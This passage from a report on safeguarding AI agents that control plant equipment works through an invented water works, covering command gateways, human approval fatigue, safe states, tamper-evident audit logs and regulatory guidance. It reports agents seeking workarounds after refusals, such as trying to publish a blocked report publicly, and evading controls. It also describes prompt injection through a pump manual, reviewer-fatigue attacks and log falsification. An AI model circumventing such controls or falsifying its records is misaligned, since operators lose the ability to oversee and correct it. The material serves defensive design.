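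Some processes are too fast for a person to approve each command. Control loops can run in milliseconds, and Das explicitly leaves them to the PLC. For these processes, a plant can let an automatic controller act within fixed limits or keep AI out of the loop.

If nobody answers a request, the gateway should treat the silence as a refusal. Otherwise an attacker could wait until the control room is busy.

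### How carefully people check

Recent measurements, mostly from programming and office tasks, are discouraging. In the largest study, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

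An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer the automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the decline during a session fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* found a similar pattern in 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do.

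Better information helps people decide whether to approve a request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests to send files, share documents and make purchases. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
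|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Giving people more information produced the larger fall, from 55.0% to 32.5%, but more than doubled the time they needed. Even in the best case, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

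Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. An operator at the water works might see one bad request in a thousand. Plant operators, however, know their process much better than these volunteers knew their imaginary offices. None of these experiments took place in a control room, so the percentages show a risk but don't predict how operators would perform. At Oldsmar, an operator noticed at once that a setting had risen more than a hundredfold, but a change from 1.3 to 1.75 mg/L would be much easier to miss.

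A plant could require two people to approve the most serious commands, and Schrock's format supports this. If each independently approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, both would approve about 6%. But two operators looking at the same misleading screen are not judging independently, and each may rely on the other to check.

#### Fewer and better requests

Sorting actions by consequence reduces the number of approval requests but may not improve the decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Their requests fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the share of actions beyond the agent's task that they blocked was 20.1 percentage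 points lower than for people who approved each action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. In all, 148 excessive actions went through, 133 of them because a person approved them. The conditions differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why the rules did worse. It does suggest that the water works should decide as much as possible in advance. If a process engineer can specify that a command is always or never acceptable, the gateway shouldn't ask an operator about it.

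If the agent adjusts the pump every 15 minutes and each adjustment needs approval, the operators get 96 requests a day. If only restarts and changes beyond the daily budget need approval, they may get two. Each request should describe the effect in the plant. "Write 360 to register 11" is accurate but doesn't help an operator decide. A better request would be "Raise the main pipe's dose from 1.6 to 1.8 mg/L. The operator's last instruction was 1.4." The gateway should calculate these figures from instrument readings, because a misled agent could supply a falsely reassuring summary.

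That kind of summary could exploit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this risk and warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers. An attacker could make the agent send 50 harmless requests before the dangerous one. The gateway can limit such attacks by accepting only a few approval requests an hour from each agent.

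The works could also test how carefully its operators check requests. Once a month, the gateway could display a deliberately wrong request, which it would refuse even if the operator approved it. If the operators approve most of these, the works shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

People are most useful for questions the gateway can't settle by calculation. The gateway can calculate a dose more reliably than a tired operator, but the operator may know that a technician is working on the pipe or that nobody asked for the change. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its automated check did much better in the test.

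### When refusal leaves the dose too high

Suppose the flow has fallen to 40 while pump 2 is still running at 2.4 L/h. The agent requests 2.8 L/h, and the gateway correctly refuses. But the dose is already 50 × 2.4 ÷ 40 = 3.0 mg/L, above the limit of 2.0, and the refusal doesn't reduce it.

The gateway's rules can prevent the agent from correcting the dose. Restoring 1.2 mg/L requires a pump rate of 0.96 L/h, below the original permitted minimum of 1.6 L/h. Widening the range isn't enough, because a single step of at most 0.4 L/h can lower the rate only to 2.0 L/h. That rate gives 2.5 mg/L, and the consequence check refuses it because the dose limits require 1.6 L/h or less. No rate satisfies both the step limit and the dose limits.

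The works can improve the consequence check by letting it release any reduction while the dose is too high. The agent could then lower the rate to 2.0 L/h and, half an hour later, to 1.6 L/h. The second cut would use up its daily budget and bring the dose only just within the limit.

The local controller needs fewer restrictions than the agent. The PLC rule described earlier immediately sets the pump to 0.024 × flow, which gives 0.96 L/h, and it should not require a signature, an entry in the agent's allowlist or anyone's approval. If the flow meter is wrong and this rule fails too, the second chlorine analyser must still be able to cut the pump's power.

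"Fail closed" means that a command is blocked, but the plant's safe state has to be decided separately. For a burner it may be "off", but a water works with its dosing pump off sends out untreated water. At the water works, the safer state is usually a steady dose of 1.2 mg/L under the PLC's control, with a complete stop as the last resort.

Once the PLC has taken over, it should keep control until an operator returns control to the agent. Otherwise the agent may treat the slower pump as a fault and request the old rate again. The agent can have permission to hand control to the PLC at any time without approval, which gives it a safe response when it cannot work out what is happening.

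#### What the agent does next

An agent that is refused permission may look for another way to act. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to try alternative paths after someone denies them permission. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the company's agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. The risk of such workarounds is another reason to make the gateway the agent's only route to the pump.

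The gateway should also count refusals. Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The works could suspend its agent and call an operator after three refusals. An attacker could then trigger a suspension by feeding the agent bad instructions, but this would do little harm as long as the PLC can run the pump without the agent.

An operator's refusal needs similar protection. After a shift change, the agent could repeat the request and get approval from someone who doesn't know it was refused. The new request should show the earlier refusal and the name of the operator who made it.

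### Should a safety function check who is asking?

The two drafts disagree about safety functions. Morrison and Whiteside say that nothing in the envelope may delay or block them, and that an emergency shutdown or a protective relay must work even if every network and source of identity information has failed. Sharif's ATTP ties the required trust level to the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 for how reliable a safety function must be.

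| Safety level | What ATTP requires |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | At least L2 for every input to the safety function |
| SIL 2 | At least L3, with two signature checks |
| SIL 3 | L4, with keys tied to hardware and two gateways |
| SIL 4 | L4, with three redundant gateway checks and a formally verified signing program |

Sharif's rule could stop the safety system at the water works from acting when it should. Suppose the second chlorine analyser signs its readings and its certificate expires on a Sunday. If the analyser then measures 3 mg/L, the safety system ignores the reading and leaves the pump running. Identity systems are also most likely to fail during a storm or a cyberattack, when the plant may most need its safety functions.

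Sharif also has a good argument. Triton reprogrammed safety controllers partly because they did not authenticate the sender. A false emergency command can also cause harm by itself, since anyone who can stop the chlorine pump can leave the town without disinfected water. In Sharif's example, the gateway refuses to let an agent with a self-signed passport open a safety relief valve, which seems right.

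Morrison and Whiteside object to this kind of refusal, but under their own rules an agent without a valid envelope couldn't open the valve either. Their draft also lists emergency stops among the actions that need a traceable authorisation, but elsewhere exempts emergency shutdowns from every check. The most sensible reading is that safety equipment may act freely on its own measurements, while an agent that asks for a stop is sending an ordinary command. On that reading, the drafts conflict less than they appear to, and the main problem is Sharif's trust requirement for the safety function's inputs.

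To satisfy both concerns, the works should keep the direct wire from the second analyser to the pump's power, and require the strictest check available, including a technician on site, for any change to the analyser's limit or program. An attacker then can't disable the cut-off over the network, and an expired certificate can't stop it from working.

### When the gateway fails

Sharif requires a failed gateway to block all traffic and a second one to take over within 100 milliseconds. The 99.999% availability target allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The draft cites no test of these requirements. A second gateway helps if the first has a hardware fault, but if both run the same software, a malformed message that crashes one can also crash the other.

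Blocking all traffic is safe only if the plant can run without it. If the PLC holds the last rate of 2.4 L/h and the flow falls to 25 overnight, the dose rises to 4.8 mg/L. The PLC should therefore monitor a regular signal from the gateway and switch to its own dosing rule if the signal stops for, say, a minute. The learned controllers described earlier had the same kind of fallback.

A failed gateway may also block operators' commands if they pass through it. For safety-critical systems, Sharif requires a hardware bypass that someone activates with a physical key, and a separate log of every use. An intruder on the network can't activate the bypass through software, but could crash the gateway and wait for the staff to turn the key, after which unsigned commands would reach the PLC. The bypass should therefore connect only the operators' workstation to the PLC, and not the agent.

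The bypass is separate from ATTP's emergency override, which issues a temporary passport with the highest trust level, L4. Using that passport alerts all registered security staff. A person has to be at the gateway, so a remote pumping station might have to wait an hour for someone to arrive. The works should also keep its dose limits in force during an override, since a problem with a passport is no reason to permit a higher dose.

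Morrison and Whiteside's draft includes no override. A state-change without a valid approval fails "without exception", even if the only approver's phone is dead. The rule applies only to commands from agents, so operators can still use the local panel. Morrison and Whiteside admit that an attacker who makes valid envelopes impossible to check can block every command from the agent. That would be a serious problem for a plant that depends on its agent for more than convenience.

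### Stopping an agent halfway

An emergency stop can create a new problem if it interrupts a sequence. Suppose the agent has to switch the works' main pipe from pump 2 to a standby pump. The normal flow is 100 and each pump runs at 2.4 L/h.

| Agent stopped after this step | Dose at that point | Safest next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the standby pump's valve | 1.2 mg/L | Close the valve again |
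| 2. Start the standby pump | 2.4 mg/L, because both pumps are running | Stop the standby pump |
| 3. Stop pump 2 | 1.2 mg/L | Finish by closing pump 2's valve |
| 4. Close pump 2's valve | 1.2 mg/L | Nothing |

If someone stops the agent after step 2, the dose stays at twice its normal level. Reversing steps 2 and 3 would be no better, because a stop between them would leave the water with no chlorine. ATTP's revocation could cause the same problem, because it cuts the agent off regardless of how far it has got through a sequence.

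The works should therefore write down the next move for every step before it allows the sequence. The PLC should carry out that move, since the agent is no longer available. Better still, an engineer could program the whole sequence into the PLC, so that the agent only requests it. Pressing the stop button would then make the PLC go to the nearest safe point.

This also gives the operator one request to consider instead of four. A request to start the standby pump looks harmless by itself, and only someone who knows that pump 2 is still running would see the danger. People also seem to examine plans more closely. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste and not safety, but they do show that somebody has read the plan.

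## What must an audit trail record, and when can it be believed?

If a dose at the invented water works is wrong despite all these checks, an investigator would trace the pump command from the operator's sentence to the chlorine in the pipe. No single program sees the whole path, so the audit trail has to combine entries from several programs. Each entry should also name the program that wrote it, because a program that caused a problem may have recorded it wrongly.

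### One pump command on record

Suppose pump 2 is running at 3.2 L/h and an operator asks the agent to lower the main pipe's dose from 1.6 to 1.4 mg/L. Soon afterwards the chlorine analyser shows 1.8 mg/L, and a technician's hand-held test confirms it. The trail might contain these illustrative entries:

| Entry | Example | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 08:59:40, operator Ortiz: "Lower the main pipe's dose to 1.4 mg/L" | Operator's screen |
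| Material the agent read | The request, a flow reading of 100 m³/h and page 12 of the pump manual | Agent's software |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and allowlist 7 | Agent's software and gateway |
| Proposed command | agent-east: set pump 2 to 2.8 L/h, with nonce and signature | Signing program |
| Checks | Signature valid, allowlist passed, predicted dose 1.4 mg/L | Gateway |
| Approval | Not required | Gateway |
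| Command sent | 09:00:01, write 280 to register 11 | Gateway, and a recorder on the cable to the PLC |
| Acknowledgement | 09:00:01, register 11 holds 280 | Cable recorder |
| Readings afterwards | 09:12, pump at 2.8 L/h, analyser at 1.8 mg/L, reservoir meter at 78 m³/h | Instruments |

The command was correct and the pump carried it out. The reservoir meter, which the gateway doesn't use, shows a flow of 78, not 100. At that flow, the dose would be 50 × 2.8 ÷ 78 = 1.8, so the gateway's own flow meter is probably wrong. Without the reservoir meter's reading, a chlorine solution that was too strong would explain the dose equally well.

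Other causes could produce the same 1.8 mg/L, but they would leave different entries:

| Cause | What the entries would show |
|---|---|
| Model error | The agent proposed 3.6 L/h, although nothing it had read suggested that rate |
| Bad allowlist | The gateway passed 3.6 L/h under a maximum of 4.0, although the engineer had approved only 3.4 |
| Forged command | The cable recorder shows a later write of 360 that matches no entry at the gateway |

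The incident can have more than one cause, because the bad allowlist causes harm only if something proposes 3.6 L/h. If page 12 of the manual contained that figure, the investigator should suspect an injected instruction before suspecting a model error.

The gateway should save its entry before it sends the command and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the trail shows a command with no result, which somebody needs to check.

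Proposed record formats cover different parts of this list. Sharif's draft requires the agent's name and trust level, the time, the nonce, the command, the signature and the verification result. Those fields would help expose a forgery but not a model error or a faulty sensor, because they leave out what the agent read and how the command affected the water. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a fuller record that also covers the agent's sources, its software versions, any approval and the observed effect. For a pump, the observed effect has to come from an instrument, not from the PLC's reply.

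Separate fields also make records easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' planted incidents, a text search for the safety check that had examined a command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct match.

*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports that in a synthetic test, no failures were diagnosed without logs of inputs and outputs, compared with 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete logs. These figures give only a rough measure of the value of complete records, since the exact numbers depend on the simulation. Even complete logs left about a fifth of the failures unexplained.

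### Records that also support live controls

Shah and Kathrotia argue in their November 2026 paper that many of the records needed for an investigation can also be used to stop an agent while it is working. Their records show what happens whenever information moves between the agent's current context, history, long-term memory and the outside world. The table applies four of these records to the water works.

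| Record | Use while the agent is running | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Source and trust label of each text | Block a pump rate taken from a supplier's manual | Find the document behind a wrong rate |
| User's limits before and after the agent condenses its history | Stop the agent if "at most 1.4 mg/L" has disappeared | Find when the agent lost the instruction |
| Each approval and how often the agent has used it | Refuse a second use | Match the action to the approval |
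| Which saved state the agent returned to after a fault | Make sure that it has discarded the abandoned attempt | Explain a decision based on discarded information |

The second row matters because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the agent's software periodically replaces older messages with a summary. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. The last row covers a less obvious fault, in which the server that runs the model retains temporary data from an abandoned attempt. In another study they cite, the leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

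Poor records also make live monitoring worse. Researchers cited in the paper replayed agents' logs through an automatic monitor, but the logs had no timestamps and rarely included approvals. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their own records on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults. The full records identified the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls and 10.8% for a common tracing format. Without the links between each text and its source, the figure fell to 48.3%. The researchers planted the kinds of fault their records were designed to reveal, so 98.3% is probably optimistic for real incidents. The fall to 48.3% is more useful because it suggests which fields to add first. A plant that logs only its agent's tool calls would have little chance of tracing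 a wrong pump rate to the manual it came from.

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain lets an investigator detect later changes to a log. Each record has a digest calculated from the record itself and the previous digest:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the record, hₙ is its digest, and H and ‖ are as in the earlier HMAC formula. Rafy's gateway for power-grid commands chains its decisions this way.

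A real digest is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one. Each digest is calculated by multiplying the previous digest by 7, adding the pump rate in hundredths of a litre per hour, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. In the right-hand column, somebody has changed the second record from 2.8 to 2.6 L/h.

| Record | Original rate | Original digest | Digest after the change |
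|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 L/h | 7 × 0 + 240 = 240, so 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 2.8 L/h | 7 × 240 + 280 = 1,960, so 960 | 7 × 240 + 260 = 1,940, so 940 |
| 3 | 3.2 L/h | 7 × 960 + 320 = 7,040, so 040 | 7 × 940 + 320 = 6,900, so 900 |

If the culprit changes only the rate, the second record no longer matches its stored digest of 960. Replacing that digest with 940 moves the mismatch to the third record, whose stored digest is still 040. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate every digest from the second record to the end of the log.

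The toy digest is easy to defeat, because a false rate of 12.8 L/h also gives 960. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a false record with the same digest.

A log can also use a secret key to calculate its digests, as HMAC does. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with such a log, including edits, deletions and swapped records. The check detected all of them, but the attacker in the test didn't have the key, and an intruder who controls the gateway might have it.

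### What the chain misses

A hash chain shows only that the remaining records are consistent with one another. Several kinds of falsification leave them consistent.

| Change to the log | Does the chain reveal it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old record and leaves the later digests alone | Yes | The chain is enough |
| Someone rewrites the log and recalculates every digest | No | An earlier digest kept elsewhere |
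| Someone deletes the latest records | No | A later digest or record count kept elsewhere |
| A program writes a false entry | No | A separate record of the same event |
| A program leaves out an entry | No | A separate record of the same event |

Anyone who holds the example log can present 240, 940 and 900 as a valid chain, or delete the third record and present the first two. If the gateway sends 3.6 L/h but records 2.8, the chain protects the false figure just as it would a correct one.

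Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The chain of digests alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final record because no later digest depended on that record. Sealing the records in batches, with one digest for each batch, made those changes detectable too. Neither method ensures a complete log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude actions that never reach their recorder.

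### Checkpoints, witnesses and write-once storage

A rewritten log can be detected if some of the evidence is kept where the person rewriting it can't reach it. That evidence can be a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest digest, usually with the number of records so far. The works could send one every five minutes to a neighbouring utility. If the neighbour has 040 as the digest of the third record, it can reject a log that gives 900 for that record.

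A checkpoint protects only the entries already in the log when it is made. An intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint, up to five minutes' worth, and falsify every new one. A digest can't restore a lost record, so the works also needs a copy of the records. Write-once storage allows new records to be added but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them before a set date. It is useful only if the gateway's administrator can't turn that protection off.

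Witnesses can detect when a log exists in two versions. If a plant shows one version to its regulator and another to its insurer, each with a valid chain, the regulator and insurer can discover this by comparing the digests they received. Public logs of website certificates use a more efficient method, in which a short proof shows that a newer log still contains the older one unchanged. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which such a proof took 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

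*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even a tamper-evident log requires trust in the operator if the operator controls it. It builds on trusted timestamps and proposes anchoring the evidence to a blockchain while keeping sensitive records off it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also use a blockchain, at a projected cost of about $2.30 per 100,000 events, but they recommend it mainly for organisations that share no trusted intermediary. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A water utility with a regulator and a willing neighbour has little reason to use a blockchain.

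### Why an agent's account is only a claim

The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software.

Such a log can mislead without anyone intending it. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the popular coding agent SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. It left replies out of its log for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also made another agent's software omit or invent a message in each of 28 runs. The log's hash chain verified every time, because the log was already false when the software sealed it.

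Careful readers miss many alterations. When the researchers altered single items in other logs, the best model reader noticed about half of the altered logs, and panels of three people noticed 37%. Comparing the agent's log with a separate record worked much better. For that record, the researchers logged all traffic between the agent's software and the model, as well as the programs it started and the files it changed. In their strictest test, they fixed the comparison rules in advance and caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

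These were short programming tasks, but a pump is in some ways easier to check. Its commands must travel along a cable, and instruments that the agent doesn't control measure its effects. The cable recorder should therefore save its data on a computer that neither the agent nor the gateway can alter. Each day, a program could compare the recorder's log with the gateway's. A write on the cable with no gateway entry suggests a forged command or a missing record, while a gateway entry with no matching write suggests that the command never left the gateway.

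The separate record also has to cover the physical result. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a software test's result from failed to "passed" before it reached the model or the log. The log of the model's traffic therefore contained the false result, and only the operating system's record of the failed program revealed it. A stuck flow meter would have the same effect at the works. The agent's log would correctly show that the agent had read 100, and only another instrument could show that the true flow was 78.

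The agent's explanation is even weaker evidence than its log. The X-ray mirror agent, for example, reported a partial layer after a run that had deposited nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator loses little without it, because the proposed command and the material the agent read are more reliable evidence.

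### Telling the agent from the operator

If the agent logs in with Ortiz's account, the trail can't show which of them changed the pump. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. An agent's signed log lists three e-mails and passes verification, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record shows who sent the fourth e-mail, which is fairer than blaming the agent by default.

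People sometimes blame an agent too quickly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

The agent therefore needs its own account and key, and each command should also name the person whose request led to it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, distinguishes actions the user directly requested, actions the agent inferred from an ambiguous request, actions it started by itself, and actions whose origin nobody can determine. At the works, investigators can tell the first three apart only if the audit trail includes the request and the material the agent read.

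This information is hard to recover later. *Auditable Agents* describes hidden signals in agents' text that can identify which agent wrote it. When all identity data was removed, this method attributed text to the right agent in only about 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. It can't be used on a twelve-byte Modbus write, which contains no text to hide a signal in.

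### Models that do not repeat themselves

Investigators can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by rerunning the program with the same input, but a language model may give a different answer the second time, and its provider may have changed the model since the incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha, 2026) cites this variability as a basic limit on reconstructing an incident. The OpenClaw study also warns that even complete inputs can't guarantee a single explanation.

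The trail should therefore contain the model's actual output and the complete text it received. That text is hard to reassemble afterwards because it can be spread across several systems, including the model provider's, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes of agent tests. The works should save it just before sending it to the model.

Rerunning the model on the saved text still helps estimate how likely a mistake is. If the model proposes 3.6 L/h in 30 of 100 runs, a model error is a plausible cause and the works should expect it to happen again. If it never does, the investigator should look harder at the other causes, though a rare model error remains possible.

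### Clocks and old controllers

Clock errors can make a legitimate command look forged. Suppose the gateway's clock is two minutes fast. The gateway records sending a command at 09:02, but the plant's database shows the pump changing speed at 09:00, so the change appears to have happened before anyone requested it.

All devices should take their time from one source and regularly log how far their clocks differ from it. The gateway can also number its commands, which preserves their order when the times are wrong. The cable recorder's entries can then be matched to the gateway's by value and order. Even with correct times, a database that reads the pump once a second can miss two changes made within the same second.

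An old controller may keep no useful log of who changed a register. In Sharif's design, the gateway logs commands instead, but it can't log a change made at the local panel. The pump's speed reading would at least show that something had changed. *A 12-Step Process for Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) Forensics* (2026) recommends comparing controller logs, sensor readings, gateway records and the supervisory system's event log to reconstruct such changes.

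An experiment with industrial equipment supports combining them. In *ProvICS*, Shibbir and Tosh (2026) staged 32 attack events against a simulated chemical reactor run by a real controller. They trained detectors on records of normal operation.

| Records used | Attack events detected |
|---|---|
| Activity on the computers and the controller | 24 |
| Modbus messages | 22 |
| Physical readings | 17 |
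| All of these together | 32 |

The combined detector raised an alarm in 1.4% of normal one-minute periods, or roughly 20 a day, so staff would need a way to sort the alarms. The test also measured only whether a detector noticed each attack, which is easier than working out who did what. The controller was a small Linux computer that could log its own programs, which an old PLC usually can't do. In one attack, the intruder put the original controller program back and erased the database's readings for the period. The works should therefore copy those readings elsewhere as they arrive.

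### Storage, retention and confidentiality

Recording the commands themselves needs little storage and adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues' records are about 512 bytes each and add 48 microseconds of delay, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model can take. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand records take up about half a megabyte, without the full texts.

The supporting evidence takes more space. The reactor produced 11.8 million Modbus packets in 48 hours of normal operation. At about 70 bytes each, that is roughly 150 gigabytes a year for one controller. Most Modbus traffic in such a system is routine readings, so the works could keep every write for years and delete the rest after a few months unless there has been an incident.

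Three months may be too short a time to keep records of the agent's actions. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga warns that logs are typically kept for 90 days. He cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. Google took about four months to confirm another. Mitiga has an interest in the subject, but the dates support his point. Sharif's draft requires records to be kept for at least three years, which is affordable because each one is only half a kilobyte.

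A detailed trail also creates risks. It may contain passwords from the agent's messages and information about individual operators, and its register addresses and limits would help an attacker plan a command that passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record's contents with a separate key, so an operator can give an auditor access to three records out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The works must protect those keys for as long as it keeps the records, because the evidence can't be read without them.

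The hash chain contains only a digest of each record's contents. The works could therefore delete an operator's personal message when its retention period ends and still verify the rest of the chain. Nobody could then check what the operator had asked for, so the works should settle any open investigation before deleting the message.

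## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

Whether the invented water works must install any of these controls depends mostly on its location. In the United States, no federal rule requires a water utility to sign an AI agent's commands, list its permitted actions or log its requests. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act will require logs and human oversight from December 2027, but only for high-risk AI, which might not include a dosing agent. None of the documents below requires a consequence check before each command.

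| Document | Who must follow it | Closest to a signature | Closest to an action allowlist | Role for people | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI in OT, December 2025 | Nobody | Nothing | Safe operating bounds | Involved in active control | The AI's inputs and outputs, under its own identity |
| US zero-trust guide for OT, April 2026 | Nobody | Signed messages | Read and write permissions for each data point | Emergency access | Privileged sessions |
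| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI | General cybersecurity | Nothing specific | Able to override and stop the AI | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers | Protection of safety software | No action beyond the machine's defined task | Able to correct the machine | Safety decisions and software changes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Protection of commands against tampering | Access control | Nothing specific | Access and changes |
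| NERC's security standards | Operators of the high-voltage grid | Secure log-in for remote users | Only approved network connections | Nothing specific to AI | Log-ins and security events |
| IEC 62443 | Anyone bound to it by a contract or law | Cryptographic protection at higher levels | Permissions for people and programs | Two approvals at the highest level | Security events |

### Advice on AI in industrial plants

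In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published the principles that deal most directly with AI in industrial plants. Following them is voluntary, according to their disclaimer.

The agencies advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a "human in the loop", but don't say whether that person should approve every command or only supervise. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest that a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state should bring in a person. The water works' plan to have an operator approve restarts and unusually large changes seems to fit this advice. Letting an LLM decide when to cut the pump's power would not, because the agencies come close to ruling out LLMs for safety decisions.

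The guidance says the plant should log the AI's inputs and outputs, and that the AI's identity in the log should differ from any ordinary user or machine account. An agent that used operator Ortiz's account would go against this advice. Owners should also decide in advance how poor the AI's performance may become before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should ask suppliers for a way to switch AI features off, and for a warning if the supplier learns that its AI can act inappropriately.

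The guidance doesn't mention command signing or an action allowlist. Its closest advice is to set safe operating bounds for devices and to check that an agent's output is within the expected range. The pump's range of 1.6 to 4.0 L/h would satisfy that, but the guidance doesn't cover cumulative budgets. The agencies may have left these measures out because they mostly have advisory systems in mind. Their example of monitoring is a maintenance system that can only read plant data, and they prefer designs that give AI no standing connection into the plant.

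### Other US guidance

CISA's zero-trust guide of April 2026 does mention signing. "Zero trust" means that a network continuously checks who is asking for access, even when the request comes from inside. The guide covers OT in general and recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, much as the industrial firewall described earlier could do for the pump's register. It also describes monitoring that defines a plant's valid behaviour and looks for anything outside it. Such monitoring could detect a bad command, but the pump might already have carried it out.

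NSA published *Hardening DoW Critical OT Environments With ZT Principles* on 8 October. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the guidance is mainly for owners of national-security and defence systems. It calls for continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications, and warns that adding AI to OT creates new ways to attack it. A civilian water utility can use the advice but isn't required to.

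In April, NSA (2026) joined Australian and other partners in announcing guidance on AI agents in critical infrastructure. The guidance recommends introducing agents gradually, with close monitoring, clear accountability and human oversight, ExecutiveGov reports.

The newest US documents may use "super intelligence" or "SI" where older ones use "artificial intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told executive agencies to change the term in official communications. The new term covers the same technologies and doesn't imply unusual capability.

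#### When an agent's action counts as an incident

On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that use them. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies' examples include manipulating physical actuators in unauthorised ways.

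"Uninstructed" has an unexpected meaning here, because the agencies treat an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. If an attacker plants a rate of 3.5 L/h in the supplier's manual and the agent follows it, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the gateway refuses a command and the agent finds a way around it without being told to, that is a control incident. The distinction makes sense for a laboratory studying its model's behaviour, but it is less useful to a water works, which has to correct the dose in both cases and may never find out who put the figure in the manual.

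The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes practices that the works could adopt, including defining each agent's scope of actions, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist, and checking that the logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. The allowlist covers only network access, so it can prevent the agent from reaching the PLC directly but can't check whether a command sets 2.8 L/h or 26 L/h.

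A Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The criticism is reasonable for a plant, where the agent's key lets it command a pump.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, which could lead to an update of its log-management guide. NIST is also revising its OT security guide and expects to release a draft later in 2026, according to Quality Digest.

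### When the EU treats AI as high-risk

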